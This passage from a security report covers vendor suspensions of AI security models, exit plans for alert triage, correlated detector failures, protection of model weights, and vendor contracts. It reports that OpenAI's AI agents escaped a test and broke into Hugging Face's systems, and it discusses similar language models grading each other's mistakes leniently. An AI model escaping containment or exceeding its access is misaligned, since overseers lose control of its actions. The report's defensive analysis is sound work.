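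Two anonymous sources told Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) that parts of the NSA could no longer use Mythos 5, though the agency might still have earlier versions. An official quoted by a journalist at The Economist said the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, had also lost Mythos. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was invited to Anthropic's programme for defenders but then learned that access was no longer possible.

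More than 100 security executives and researchers signed an open letter against the order. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* summarises their argument that defenders need such models to repair code before adversaries find the flaws, and that comparable abilities were available elsewhere. The second claim somewhat weakens the first, because the more easily a defender could switch to another model, the less the suspension hurt. Customers had also had Fable 5 for only three days, so few can have built much around it. A suspension after a year of use would test their dependence on the model much more severely. None of these accounts identifies an attack that succeeded because a defender had lost the model.

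### Kaspersky and Cursor

The US ban on Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, gave customers just over three months before updates stopped. On 20 June 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited Kaspersky from selling its security products in the United States, citing the Russian government's power over the company. New sales had to stop on 20 July and updates on 29 September. Customers could legally keep using the software after that, but without updates.

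Kaspersky closed its US business and arranged to move its American home users to another product, UltraAV. In September many of them found that an update had replaced Kaspersky with UltraAV, and some complained that they had not expected it. The switch avoided a gap in protection, but a company they had not chosen now had a privileged agent on their machines.

The third case was a commercial dispute over Cursor, a code editor that offers language models from several developers. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI gave notice on 28 August 2026 that it would withdraw its models on 12 November and supply no new ones before then. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken their contracts. The agreement with Cursor allowed OpenAI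 to cancel after a change of ownership.

Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be neutral infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). He said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. Users could have connected their own OpenAI accounts, but these would not have worked for autocomplete, background agents or automations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026). A company that ran code checks as a Cursor automation would have lost them even if it paid OpenAI directly.

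The cut-off never happened. OpenAI extended access on the day of the deadline and did not set a new one, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement covering its GPT-6 models. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on how customers use the models, but neither company disclosed the financial terms. Customers who had spent the autumn moving to another model could not have known that the move would prove unnecessary.

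| | Kaspersky, 2024 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Cursor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 101 days before updates stopped | None | 76 days |
| What customers stood to lose | Updates, and with them accuracy | Both models at once | OpenAI's models inside one product |
| Replacement | Another company's antivirus | Older Anthropic models, or another vendor's | Other models in Cursor, or the user's own OpenAI account for some functions |
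| Outcome | Kaspersky left the US market | Access returned after 19 days, with a stricter classifier | OpenAI reversed its decision |

A customer with 76 or 101 days' notice can properly trial a replacement, but a customer with no notice can use only what it has already prepared.

### Programmes that admit selected defenders

Some customers never get access to the strongest models for finding software flaws. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected organisations an early model called Mythos Preview. The project began with more than 40 organisations and had about 200 by June. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* names Amazon Web Services, Apple, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. Members scanned their own code and paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic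 has not published its exact admission criteria.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement called Daybreak. The public version of its Astra model refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would use Daybreak to widen access with less restrictive safeguards.

The case for restricting access is that attackers could also use the model to find flaws. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic says Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws between April and late May. If everyone had received the model on the same day, attackers could have searched the same programs while the owners were still writing patches. A head start helps most when patches reach users quickly, as with a self-updating web browser, and much less with factory equipment that its owner patches once a year.

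One objection to restricted access is that the vendor decides who counts as a defender. Axios (2026) reported in April that the US cybersecurity agency CISA was not among the organisations with access. A small AI developer is less likely to get access than a bank, though the same attackers may want its model weights.

Restrictions on access can also fail. *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, states that unauthorised users reached Mythos through a contractor. According to the open letter, Chinese open-weight models are also only months behind the best American ones. If that is right, a restricted release gives defenders a few months at most. That may still be worthwhile if the members use the time to patch software that everyone depends on.

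Glasswing membership gives little assurance of continued access. Some members kept access to Mythos Preview during the June suspension, while ENISA lost the access it had been promised. Participants were unsure at first which models the order covered.

### When the model refuses the defender

A customer in good standing can also lose access to a model for a single task. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, discovered that AI agents had broken into its internal systems. OpenAI later found that the agents were its own models, which had escaped from a test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's staff tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the log to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack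 commands and malicious code.

The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, which they ran on Hugging Face's own machines. It helped them finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days, and no stolen credentials left the company. Hugging Face does not name the models that refused, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already begun investigating with open-source models when the two companies made contact.

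This one documented case doesn't show how often such refusals happen, but its cause is general. An incident responder and an attacker may submit exactly the same text, so adjusting a classifier's threshold can't separate them. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. To admit only the responder, a provider needs evidence about who is asking. Programmes such as Glasswing collect that evidence, but a responder has to apply before the incident.

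Refusals are also more likely on real attacks than on false alarms, because real attacks contain more of the text that triggers a safeguard. The network from earlier sections has 1,020 alerts a day, 20 of them real. If a triage model refused ten alerts in a day and all ten were real attacks, it would have refused half of the real attacks while answering 99% of all alerts.

Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. It adds that it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

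### An exit plan for alert triage

An exit plan is a tested way to keep operating when a vendor's product fails, is withdrawn or must be replaced. Suppose an AI developer has the network above and uses one hosted model to close alerts that look harmless. Two analysts are on duty at all hours, and each alert takes five minutes to investigate. The error rates below are invented, but the developer could measure its own.

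| Triage | Alerts left for people each day | Analyst time needed | Attacks that nobody examines each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 120 | 10 hours | 0.4 |
| Open-weight fallback | 319 | 27 hours | 1 |
| No model | 1,020 | 85 hours, with 48 available | 8.7 |

The last row assumes that the analysts examine 576 alerts, picked at random. Over a 19-day suspension, they would leave about 165 attacks unexamined with no model, 19 with the fallback and 8 with the hosted model. The fallback is therefore still well worth having, even though it makes more than twice as many mistakes as the hosted model.

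In the first hour after the developer loses access, detectors must keep running and blocking, which they can do if they don't depend on the triage model. Every alert must go into a queue that the developer controls. The most dangerous mistake would be for the software to treat a missing answer as "harmless" and close the alert, so an error or a refusal should always leave it open.

| Time since the model stopped | What happens |
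|---|---|
| 0–5 minutes | A program that sends the model a known test alert every minute gets an error or refusal and pages the person on duty |
| 5–15 minutes | Fixed rules send every alert about the weight store, build pipeline, model gateway or administrators' accounts straight to an analyst |
| 15–45 minutes | Staff start the fallback model and give it the waiting alerts, oldest first |
| 45–60 minutes | A manager decides whether to call in more analysts, and which automatic actions to suspend |

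About 43 alerts arrive in that hour and the analysts can read 24, so the order in which they read them matters. If the rules flag one alert in ten, the analysts can read all the flagged alerts and still have time for others.

If a developer loses access to the vendor's model, it should first fall back on the rules, which need no model and can run on any machine. The second fallback could be an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, which according to Forkast has 744 billion parameters and a permissive MIT licence. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 744 gigabytes, so they fit on a server with eight processors that have 141 gigabytes of memory each. That server should be outside the training cluster, because an intruder in the cluster could otherwise tamper with the triage. A smaller developer might accept a smaller model that only ranks alerts and never closes them.

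A second hosted model is quicker to arrange and would have provided a substitute during the June suspension. It might not have helped Hugging Face, because more than one model refused its requests. No vendor can switch off a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, but a developer with government customers might have to stop using one if it is Chinese. UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* reports that two committees of the US House of Representatives have proposed banning Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work.

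**Testing.** Each month, staff can run both models on the frozen reference set described earlier. The set should include real attack commands, because a model that refuses to analyze them may still accept harmless samples. A few times a year, someone should revoke the hosted model's access key without warning the analysts, then measure how long it takes to switch to the other model and check whether any alerts are lost. TecAdmin recommends storing the model's name in one place so that changing it takes a one-line edit, but the settings may need to change too. For example, GPT-5 accepted a "minimal" reasoning setting that is not among those listed for its successors.

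The developer also needs to rehearse its response to orders that apply to only some users. Greenberg Traurig warns that a company may have to stop foreign employees from reaching a controlled model even indirectly, through an internal tool. The developer therefore needs a list of every tool that calls the model and everyone who uses each tool.

**Data to export.** The developer should copy these out every day, because a suspended customer may be unable to log in:

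- the alerts, with the logs behind them
- the model's verdicts and reasons, and the analysts' corrections
- the instructions given to the model and the list of who owns each machine
- the examples used for fine-tuning, since a fine-tuned model disappears along with the one beneath it

An organization that uses a vendor's security model should also know what data the vendor keeps. Anthropic, for example, requires customer data for Fable 5 to be retained for 30 days, and that data can include security logs, which often contain passwords.

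In this example, the fallback leaves analysts nearly three times as much work, which two people can manage for a few weeks but perhaps not for a year. It would probably do worst on attacks spread over many machines and days. Nobody outside the developer updates it or helps when it breaks, and its training doesn't cover attack methods that appeared afterward. Staff can offset some of these weaknesses by letting it close only the most routine kinds of alert.

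When the vendor restores access, the developer should run the reference set again before switching back. A customer returning to Fable 5 in July would have had to test two models, because the new classifier sent some requests to Opus 4.8.

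## Whether a second, different safeguard helps

The fallback model in the exit plan is unused until the hosted model stops working. A developer could instead run both models every day and use each to check the other's verdicts, or install a second detector beside the first. How much protection this adds depends mainly on whether the two tools miss the same attacks.

Two safeguards fail independently if a miss by one does not change the chance that the other misses. Buying from two vendors does not guarantee this, because they may license the same language model or train their detectors on the same malware samples. A single vendor, meanwhile, may sell a trained detector and a simple traffic limit that fail for unrelated reasons. Ghanem makes this point about IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for judging whether a checker is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer.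 Two organisations could meet all three conditions but still use the same model and have the same blind spots.

### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee, who were studying programs written by separate teams, explained why the true figure is usually higher: some inputs are hard for everyone. Let a(x) be the chance that detector A misses attack x, and b(x) the chance that detector B misses it. If chance alone decides which of them misses a given attack, then across all attacks

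joint miss rate = (A's miss rate × B's miss rate) + Cov(a, b)

The covariance is positive when A and B tend to have trouble with the same attacks, and negative when each tends to catch what the other misses.

Now suppose that 10% of attacks are hard and the rest are easy, and that each detector misses 82% of the hard ones and 2% of the easy ones. Each detector still misses 10% overall. But 67% of the hard attacks and 0.04% of the easy ones get past both detectors, so the joint miss rate is about 6.8%, of which the covariance contributes 5.8 percentage points. A buyer who expected the second detector to catch 90% of what the first one missed would find that it caught 32%.

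Adding more detectors of the same kind reduces the share of missed attacks only slowly. RAND's benchmark for its highest security level has eight independent layers. If each layer missed 10% of attacks and the layers were independent, one attack in 100 million would get through. Eight detectors like the two in the example would let through about 2% of attacks, because a hard attack has a 20% chance of passing all eight.

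Two safeguards can also miss fewer attacks together than they would if their failures were independent, as Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989. Suppose A misses 82% of one tenth of attacks and 2% of the rest, and B does the same with a different tenth. Each misses 10% of attacks overall, but both miss the same attack only 0.36% of the time, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. If B instead missed 10% of the attacks outside its weak tenth, its overall miss rate would rise to 17%, but the joint rate would still be only 1.1%. A less accurate product can therefore be a better second safeguard than a more accurate one that has trouble with the same attacks as A.

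### Measuring the overlap

Ghanem defines a coincident-failure ratio for a builder, such as a model that writes code, and a checker that looks for flaws in the code:

ratio = share of outputs with a flaw that the checker misses / (builder's flaw rate × checker's miss rate on flaws from elsewhere)

For example, suppose a model writes 1,000 functions, of which 50 contain a flaw. The checker misses 20% of flaws planted by other people, so if its misses are independent of the builder's mistakes, we would expect 10 of the 50 to get past it. If 20 do, the ratio of actual to expected misses is 2. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a ratio below 1 means the checker is unusually good at catching this builder's mistakes. The planted flaws have to come from someone other than the builder, because otherwise the checker's miss rate would already include any weakness the two share.

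With two detectors there is no builder, so a buyer needs a slightly different ratio. It is the number of staged attacks that both detectors missed, divided by the number both would be expected to miss if they failed independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that a buyer can use for the expected number. If detector A misses F₁ of T tests and detector B misses F₂, they should share F₁F₂/T misses by chance.

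A buyer could run 500 staged attacks past both detectors, with blocking switched off so that neither stops an attack before it reaches the other. If each detector missed 50 attacks and the misses were independent, the expected number missed by both would be 5, with a standard deviation of about 2. The detectors in the example would both miss about 34, which is 6.8 times the expected number.

The ratio is harder to estimate for good detectors. If each missed only 10 of the 500 and their misses were independent, the expected number of shared misses would be 0.2, with an 18% chance of at least one. A single shared miss would give a ratio of 5 but would be very weak evidence that the misses are related. In that case the buyer might do better to report the raw counts.

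Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each class of flaw, and again after every model change. A buyer should also look at the combined figures. In the worked example, the ratio is 1 for both hard and easy attacks because the misses are independent within each group, and it is 6.8 only when the groups are combined. A class-by-class report could therefore look reassuring even though both detectors missed two thirds of the hard attacks.

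### Programs written separately that fail together

In the classic 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write a program from the same specification without talking to one another. The program took radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before running on a million random inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and later work traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

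Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the programmers. They made 69 attempts using combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 passed the same 200-case screen. Of a million inputs, 429 caused two or more programs to fail together, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Programs in different languages, written by different companies' agents, often failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake came from a shortcut in checking whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

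Redundancy still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took the majority answer in each. The groups averaged 131 failures per million inputs, compared with 387 for single programs. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

Voting among three programs could correct a mistake made by one of them, but not a mistake shared by two. One bad program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of the average of 387 failures per program. The other 47 averaged about 173. In a triple, two better programs could outvote the bad one. The worst triples failed on 419 inputs, and the published figures fit a pool in which 18 of the 48 programs made the same mistake on those inputs. About 31% of triples would then contain at least two of the 18, which gives an average of 131 failures per triple.

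Nogueira and colleagues found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 models. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability, measured as the share of cases in which the result passed every test, from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and the share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

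### What a second antivirus engine adds

A program with an exact specification is only a rough analogy for a detector. Researchers at City University London and their collaborators tested security products directly in *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues, 2009). They collected 1,599 malware files from decoy computers in 2008 and submitted each file daily, generally for 30 days, to VirusTotal, which scans files with many vendors' engines.

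None of the 32 engines detected every file on every day. Counting an alarm from either engine as a detection, 91 of the 496 possible pairs (18%) detected everything, and 163 (33%) did better than the best single engine. Other pairs gained nothing because the second engine also missed everything the better one missed. Combining two weak engines rarely helped. Of the 15 pairs formed from the six weakest engines, 14 still missed more than 10% of submissions, whereas 46 of the 91 pairs formed from the 14 strongest detected everything.

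Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Diversity for Security*, reanalysed the same files with larger groups of engines. They first removed the six weakest engines, because including them would have exaggerated the benefit a sensible buyer could expect from combining engines. Cukier, Gashi and colleagues (2013), in *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?*, repeated the study with 922 files collected in August 2012, again without the weakest engines.

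| | 2008 malware | 2012 malware |
|---|---|---|
| Engines compared | 26 | 35 |
| Pairs that caught everything | 25% | Under 12% |
| Triples that caught everything | 52% | Under 24% |
| Most engines that missed the same file | 14 | 31 |

A second engine helped in both years, though less in 2012. The last row shows that the engines' misses were far from independent. The 35 engines in the 2012 study missed 0.3% of submissions on average. If their misses had been independent, probably none of the roughly 20,000 daily submissions would have got past even five engines, but at least one file got past 31.

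VirusTotal may itself make the engines more alike. Bishop and colleagues note that it shares the files it receives with all the vendors. This improves detection generally, but it also means that competing vendors learn from the same samples, and their products probably miss many of the same attacks.

Using two engines also shortened the time a new file went undetected, since only the faster vendor had to respond. It gave some protection against updates that made an engine worse. In the 2008 data, one engine at least temporarily stopped detecting 586 files it had previously caught.

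These studies tested only the part of each product that matches files against known patterns. Detectors that learn from examples might share more of their mistakes, or fewer. Gashi and colleagues could group 1,054 of the 1,599 files into just 81 families, so many of the files were closely related. Because every file was malicious, the studies could not measure false alarms.

### Language models that accept each other's mistakes

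Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured shared mistakes among language models. They started from the fact that accurate models often agree by chance. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. An existing measure corrects for this:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

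k is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always fail together. The two detectors in the worked example agree on 93.5% of attacks, so their k is 0.64. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

In one experiment, nine models judged the answers that 39 models gave to 8,707 hard exam questions, without seeing the correct answers. All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation averaged 0.84, partly because more accurate models also resembled the judges more. Adjusting for accuracy reduced it to between 0.35 and 0.65. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, but on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%.

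If a company lets one language model close alerts and has another review the closures, the reviewing model may agree with a mistaken closure because it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues also found that models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable, so the two best models on the market may be a poor pair. The models they tested are now old, and the tests used exam questions rather than security logs, so a buyer should measure how often its own two models make the same mistakes on its own alerts.

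### Attackers who choose their attacks

The experiments averaged results over inputs that were not chosen to defeat a particular pair of tools. An attacker who wants a company's model weights will prefer inputs that the company's detectors are likely to miss.

| Share of attacks that are hard | Each detector misses | Both detectors miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 6.8% |
| 50% | 42% | 34% |
| 100% | 82% | 67% |

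The detectors are the same in every row, and only the attackers' behaviour changes. The pair with different weak spots holds up far better because, whichever kind of attack the intruder chooses, at least one detector rarely misses it. Both detectors therefore miss at most 1.6% of attacks (82% of 2%). A buyer worried about a capable thief should care more about the highest joint miss rate for any one kind of attack than about the average.

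Ghanem also argues against using tools with a common origin because inputs designed to mislead one model often mislead similar ones, and anyone who plants bad examples in a public dataset can affect every model trained on it. Attackers can buy many commercial detectors and study them at leisure, but they can't buy a rule that the developer wrote and kept private.

### Voting rules and what they cost

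Anyone who uses two tools has to decide what to do when they disagree. The next table shows results for the detectors with the same weak spots, plus a third like them, in the earlier network with 1,000,000 events and 20 attacks a day. Each detector has a false positive rate of 0.1%. In the last column, 500 of each detector's 1,000 false alarms are for the same events.

| Rule | Attacks missed | False alarms a day, none shared | False alarms a day, half shared |
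|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Alert if either of two fires | 6.8% | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Alert only if both fire | 13.2% | 0 | 500 |
| Alert if two of three fire | 9.3% | 0 | 500 |

Alerting when either of two detectors fires can double the number of false alarms. At five minutes each, an extra 1,000 false alarms a day would take analysts 83 hours to check, and the company would catch about two more attacks every three days. Alerting only when both detectors fire raises the number of missed attacks by a third. Alerting when at least two of three detectors fire misses nearly as many attacks as using a single detector, because at least two of the three usually miss a hard attack.

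*Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2012) measured how much requiring engines to agree reduced detection of the 2008 malware. Of the 2,600 possible groups of three engines, 1,353 caught everything when one alarm was enough, but only 119 did when two engines had to agree. Larger groups did not improve majority voting, because more engines then had to agree. A fixed threshold of two or three alarms worked better, because each added engine was another chance to reach it.

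Majority voting did much better on the 2012 malware, where over a third of the possible groups of 27 or 29 engines caught all of it. Cukier and colleagues suggest that majority voting could therefore appeal to administrators who have trouble with false alarms, but few administrators would want to run 27 engines.

A company can also use different rules for different actions. It might send an analyst every alert from either detector, but isolate a machine automatically only when both fire. Before automating isolation, it should find out how many false alarms the two detectors share. If they share none, nearly every double alarm is a real attack. If they share 500 a day, only about 17 of 517 double alarms are real, and automatic isolation would usually be a mistake. Detectors are likely to share false alarms about legitimate but unusual work, such as the release of a new model.

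Each extra privileged agent adds the risks described earlier, so it may be better to keep one agent on each machine and run the second detector elsewhere. Bishop and colleagues describe CloudAV, a research system in which a small program on each machine sends suspicious files to a central service that scans them with several engines. The machines store the service's verdicts, and in a six-month university trial they could handle more than 99% of cases locally. The central service holds copies of the organisation's files and needs its own protection, but a bug in one of its engines would not crash a training node.

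### Ways to make the second safeguard different

Ghanem lists six things that two tools can have in common: their training data, model ancestry, training procedure and vendor, surrounding software and prompts, method of checking, and the standard they check against. Changing vendors deals with only some of these. He cites a study in which nine models from several vendors wrote roughly 331,000 programs. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same errors.

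| Second safeguard | What it changes | What could still defeat both safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Another vendor's detector | The engineers, updates and administrator accounts | An attack missing from the samples that both vendors use |
| A detector built on another model family | Some of the model's typical errors | Errors learned from public data that both families used |
| A detector that reads another data source | The events it can observe | An attack that looks normal in both sources |
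| Deterministic rules | The method, since nothing learns from examples | An attack that nobody wrote a rule for, or altered logs |
| A limit on outbound traffic | The need to recognise an attack at all | A route that bypasses the limit, or an account that controls both safeguards |
| A restriction enforced by hardware | Whether software can remove the restriction | A hardware flaw, or an insider with physical access |

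Adding another data source can help more than adding another model. Two detectors that read the same log will both fail if the log stops, however different their models are. A separate device that records network traffic would still capture a large transfer after an intruder had switched off the monitoring agent on a server.

Rules and limits cover less than a trained detector does. A limit on outbound traffic can delay the theft of model weights, which are very large files, but it won't stop anyone from copying a few pages of research notes. A developer that wants to protect its methods as well as its weights therefore still needs detectors.

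### Applying this to model weights

Traffic limits protect weights especially well because weights are so much larger than a model's normal output. Suppose a service sends ten million replies a day, averaging two kilobytes each, or 20 gigabytes a day. If a router caps outgoing traffic at that amount, a thief would need at least 50 days to remove a one-terabyte file, even if no legitimate replies were sent during that time. Without a limit, the same transfer took 13 minutes in the earlier example. A thief who took a smaller, less precise copy of the model would need proportionally less time.

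Suppose the developer's detector misses 10% of attempted thefts, and the traffic limit fails in 5% of attempts because of a mistake in its settings or a forgotten second connection. Suppose also that the two fail independently. Both rates are invented.

| Second safeguard | Attempts that get past both |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| A detector with the same weak spots | 6.8% |
| A detector with different weak spots | 0.4% |
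| A traffic limit with its own administrators | 0.5% |
| A traffic limit controlled from the detector's administrator account, which thieves obtain in 2% of attempts | 2.5% |

The traffic limit is five times less effective when it shares an administrator account with the detector, even though the two work in completely different ways. Separate accounts with separate hardware keys would restore most of the lost effectiveness at little cost.

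A faulty limit can go unnoticed, as the open internet connection at Irregular did for about three months. Staff should test it on a schedule by trying to send a harmless file larger than the limit allows.

Enforcing the limit in hardware would protect it from an intruder who has taken over the administrators' accounts. For example, a device on the only outgoing cable could count bytes and require someone in the machine room to turn a key before letting more data out. This would also slow legitimate work, such as moving a model to another site in an emergency. The fully isolated network in the draft SL5 standard is even safer, but it is impractical for a company that serves the model to the public from the same machines.

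Pairs of safeguards can share suppliers that their brand names don't reveal.

| Pair | Same cloud? | Same threat feed? | Same underlying model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vendors' antivirus engines, both on VirusTotal | Possibly, if both analyse files on rented servers | Yes, at least in part | Possibly, if one vendor licenses the other's engine |
| Two vendors' language-model assistants | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly, if both license one developer's model |
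| A cloud provider's detector and a traffic limit set in that provider's console | Yes | No, the limit uses none | No, the limit uses none |
| A vendor's detector and a limit on the developer's own router | No | No | No |

In the third pair, one outage or one stolen cloud account could disable both the detector and the limit, even though they work differently. A developer that rents its cluster could easily miss this. Two products from one AI developer can also fail together. A company that used Fable 5 to triage alerts and Mythos 5 to find flaws would have lost both in the June suspension.

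For entries marked "possibly" in the table, the buyer has to ask the vendors. Each vendor should be able to name the cloud that hosts its console, its main sources of malware samples and the model behind any assistant. These can change while the product's name stays the same, so the buyer also needs notice of changes and should then measure the overlap again.

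## Who is responsible under contracts, standards and law

A vendor doesn't have to tell a buyer which cloud, threat data and language model its product depends on unless a contract or law requires it. The same is true of most of the checks described so far, from version numbers to audits. Responsibility for a security tool can mean choosing it, running it, correcting it or paying when it fails, and these duties usually fall on different organisations.

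| Duty | Vendor | Customer | Auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Describes the product truthfully | Decides what the tool will protect and accepts the remaining risk | Reports error rates against stated criteria | May require a risk assessment or ban a supplier |
| Running | Hosts the cloud part and sends updates | Sets permissions and responds to alerts | Checks that the tested version is the one in use | Inspects the companies it supervises |
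| Correcting | Repairs the software and retrains the model | Reports errors and can restrict or remove the tool | Repeats the failed test | Can order or recommend changes, if the law covers the product |
| Paying | Pays up to a limit in the contract | Bears the rest, less any insurance | Answers for its own mistakes, usually up to a limit | Can fine, but rarely compensates anyone |

The vendor has the most power to correct a security tool, but the customer bears most of the losses when it fails. A contract can give the customer more control over the tool or make the vendor pay for more of those losses.

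### Clauses that decide whether oversight is possible

| Clause | What a customer could ask for | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of model changes | A version number in every alert, and a week's warning of a new model | The customer doesn't know when to repeat its tests |
| Control over update timing | The right to delay program and content updates separately for each group of machines | A faulty update reaches the whole cluster at once |
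| Log access | Raw events, verdicts and console actions, in a format other products can read | Nobody outside the vendor can reconstruct a missed attack |
| Audit rights | Staged attacks and failure tests by an outside firm that the customer chooses | The test itself may break the contract |
| Publication of results | Permission to share error counts after the vendor has commented | Each customer has to discover the same weakness alone |
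| Incident notice | A warning within 24 hours of a breach at the vendor | The customer keeps trusting stolen accounts |
| Data export | Daily copies during the contract and 60 days to collect the rest afterwards | The customer loses its alert history when it leaves |
| Liability cap | A higher limit for faulty updates and for intrusions through the vendor | The customer bears nearly all of a large loss |

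Large customers can negotiate such clauses, but a small AI developer may have to accept the vendor's published terms. CrowdStrike's standard terms forbid stress tests, competitive benchmarking and the publication of performance data, though a customer may compare products for its own internal use. That exception would probably cover the staged attacks in the earlier audit plan. But stopping the agent on ten machines to see what happens might count as a stress test, so the customer should get written permission first.

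The same terms bar CrowdStrike's competitors from viewing the product. Some firms that test security also sell security products, so the terms could prevent a customer from using the auditor it prefers. A firm without competing products could probably qualify as a contractor if it accepted confidentiality duties.

Under SentinelOne's agreement, what customers learn about the product by using it is confidential, which would probably stop two customers from comparing miss rates. The agreement also gives SentinelOne ownership of detections and telemetry. Even if SentinelOne doesn't withhold these records, a customer with an exit plan needs a written right to copy and keep them. SentinelOne can also amend the agreement at its sole discretion, and customers accept the changes by continuing to use the product. Any right that matters to oversight should therefore be in a separately signed document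 that overrides later terms.

SentinelOne normally allows 30 days for a trial and limits its liability for trial products to $100. A buyer can stage 300 attacks in 30 days but can't learn how fast the model's performance declines.

A warranty can also undermine a customer's right to delay updates. The warranty for a managed version of CrowdStrike's product (CrowdStrike (2021)) paid out after a breach only if the affected machine ran the newest version of the agent or one of the two before it. A customer that stayed on an even older version to avoid faulty updates would have lost the warranty. The contract should say how long a customer may delay an update without losing other rights.

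Automatic responses need a similar provision. In its terms for a managed CrowdStrike service, the British telecommunications company BT disclaims responsibility for the effects of automatic action on any device that the customer has not told it to exclude. A developer that forgot to exclude its training nodes would therefore have to pay for a run that BT interrupted by mistake.

None of these terms commits the vendor to a maximum miss rate. CrowdStrike tells investors that it typically warrants its cloud services to perform in line with industry standards and its own documentation. A product can meet that warranty while missing many attacks. A customer could instead write the audit's pass marks into the contract, with the right to end the contract and recover unused fees if the product fails the audit twice. Vendors may accept this more readily than a duty to pay damages, since they could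 lose at most the price of the product.

### Delta v. CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights after the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 and puts its losses at over $500 million. Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024) reports that CrowdStrike's lawyer put the company's liability at less than $10 million, which is under 2% of the losses Delta claims.

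The difference comes mainly from the contract the companies signed in June 2022. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* explains that the contract limits each side's liability and excludes indirect and consequential damages. For an airline, those could include much of the cost of a cancelled flight. CrowdStrike also blames Delta's slow recovery on outdated systems and says the airline refused help.

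Delta sued in a Georgia state court on 25 October 2024, and CrowdStrike filed its own suit the same day. Besides breach of contract, Delta alleged gross negligence, computer trespass and fraud, because a court may award more than the cap for conduct worse than an ordinary breach. CrowdStrike asked the court to dismiss most of these other claims, but not the contract claim. According to CRN's *CrowdStrike Seeks Dismissal For Most Of Delta Lawsuit Claims*, it argued that Georgia law does not let a customer turn a breach of contract into a series of other wrongs.

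On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta's gross negligence and trespass claims against CrowdStrike to proceed but narrowed its fraud claim. At that stage she had to decide only whether Delta's allegations, if true, could support its claims. Delta's general arguments for recovering more than the contract allowed did not persuade her. According to CrowdStrike, as reported in Fox 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*, the negligence claim survived because Delta alleged a "confidential relationship", which courts seldom find between businesses.

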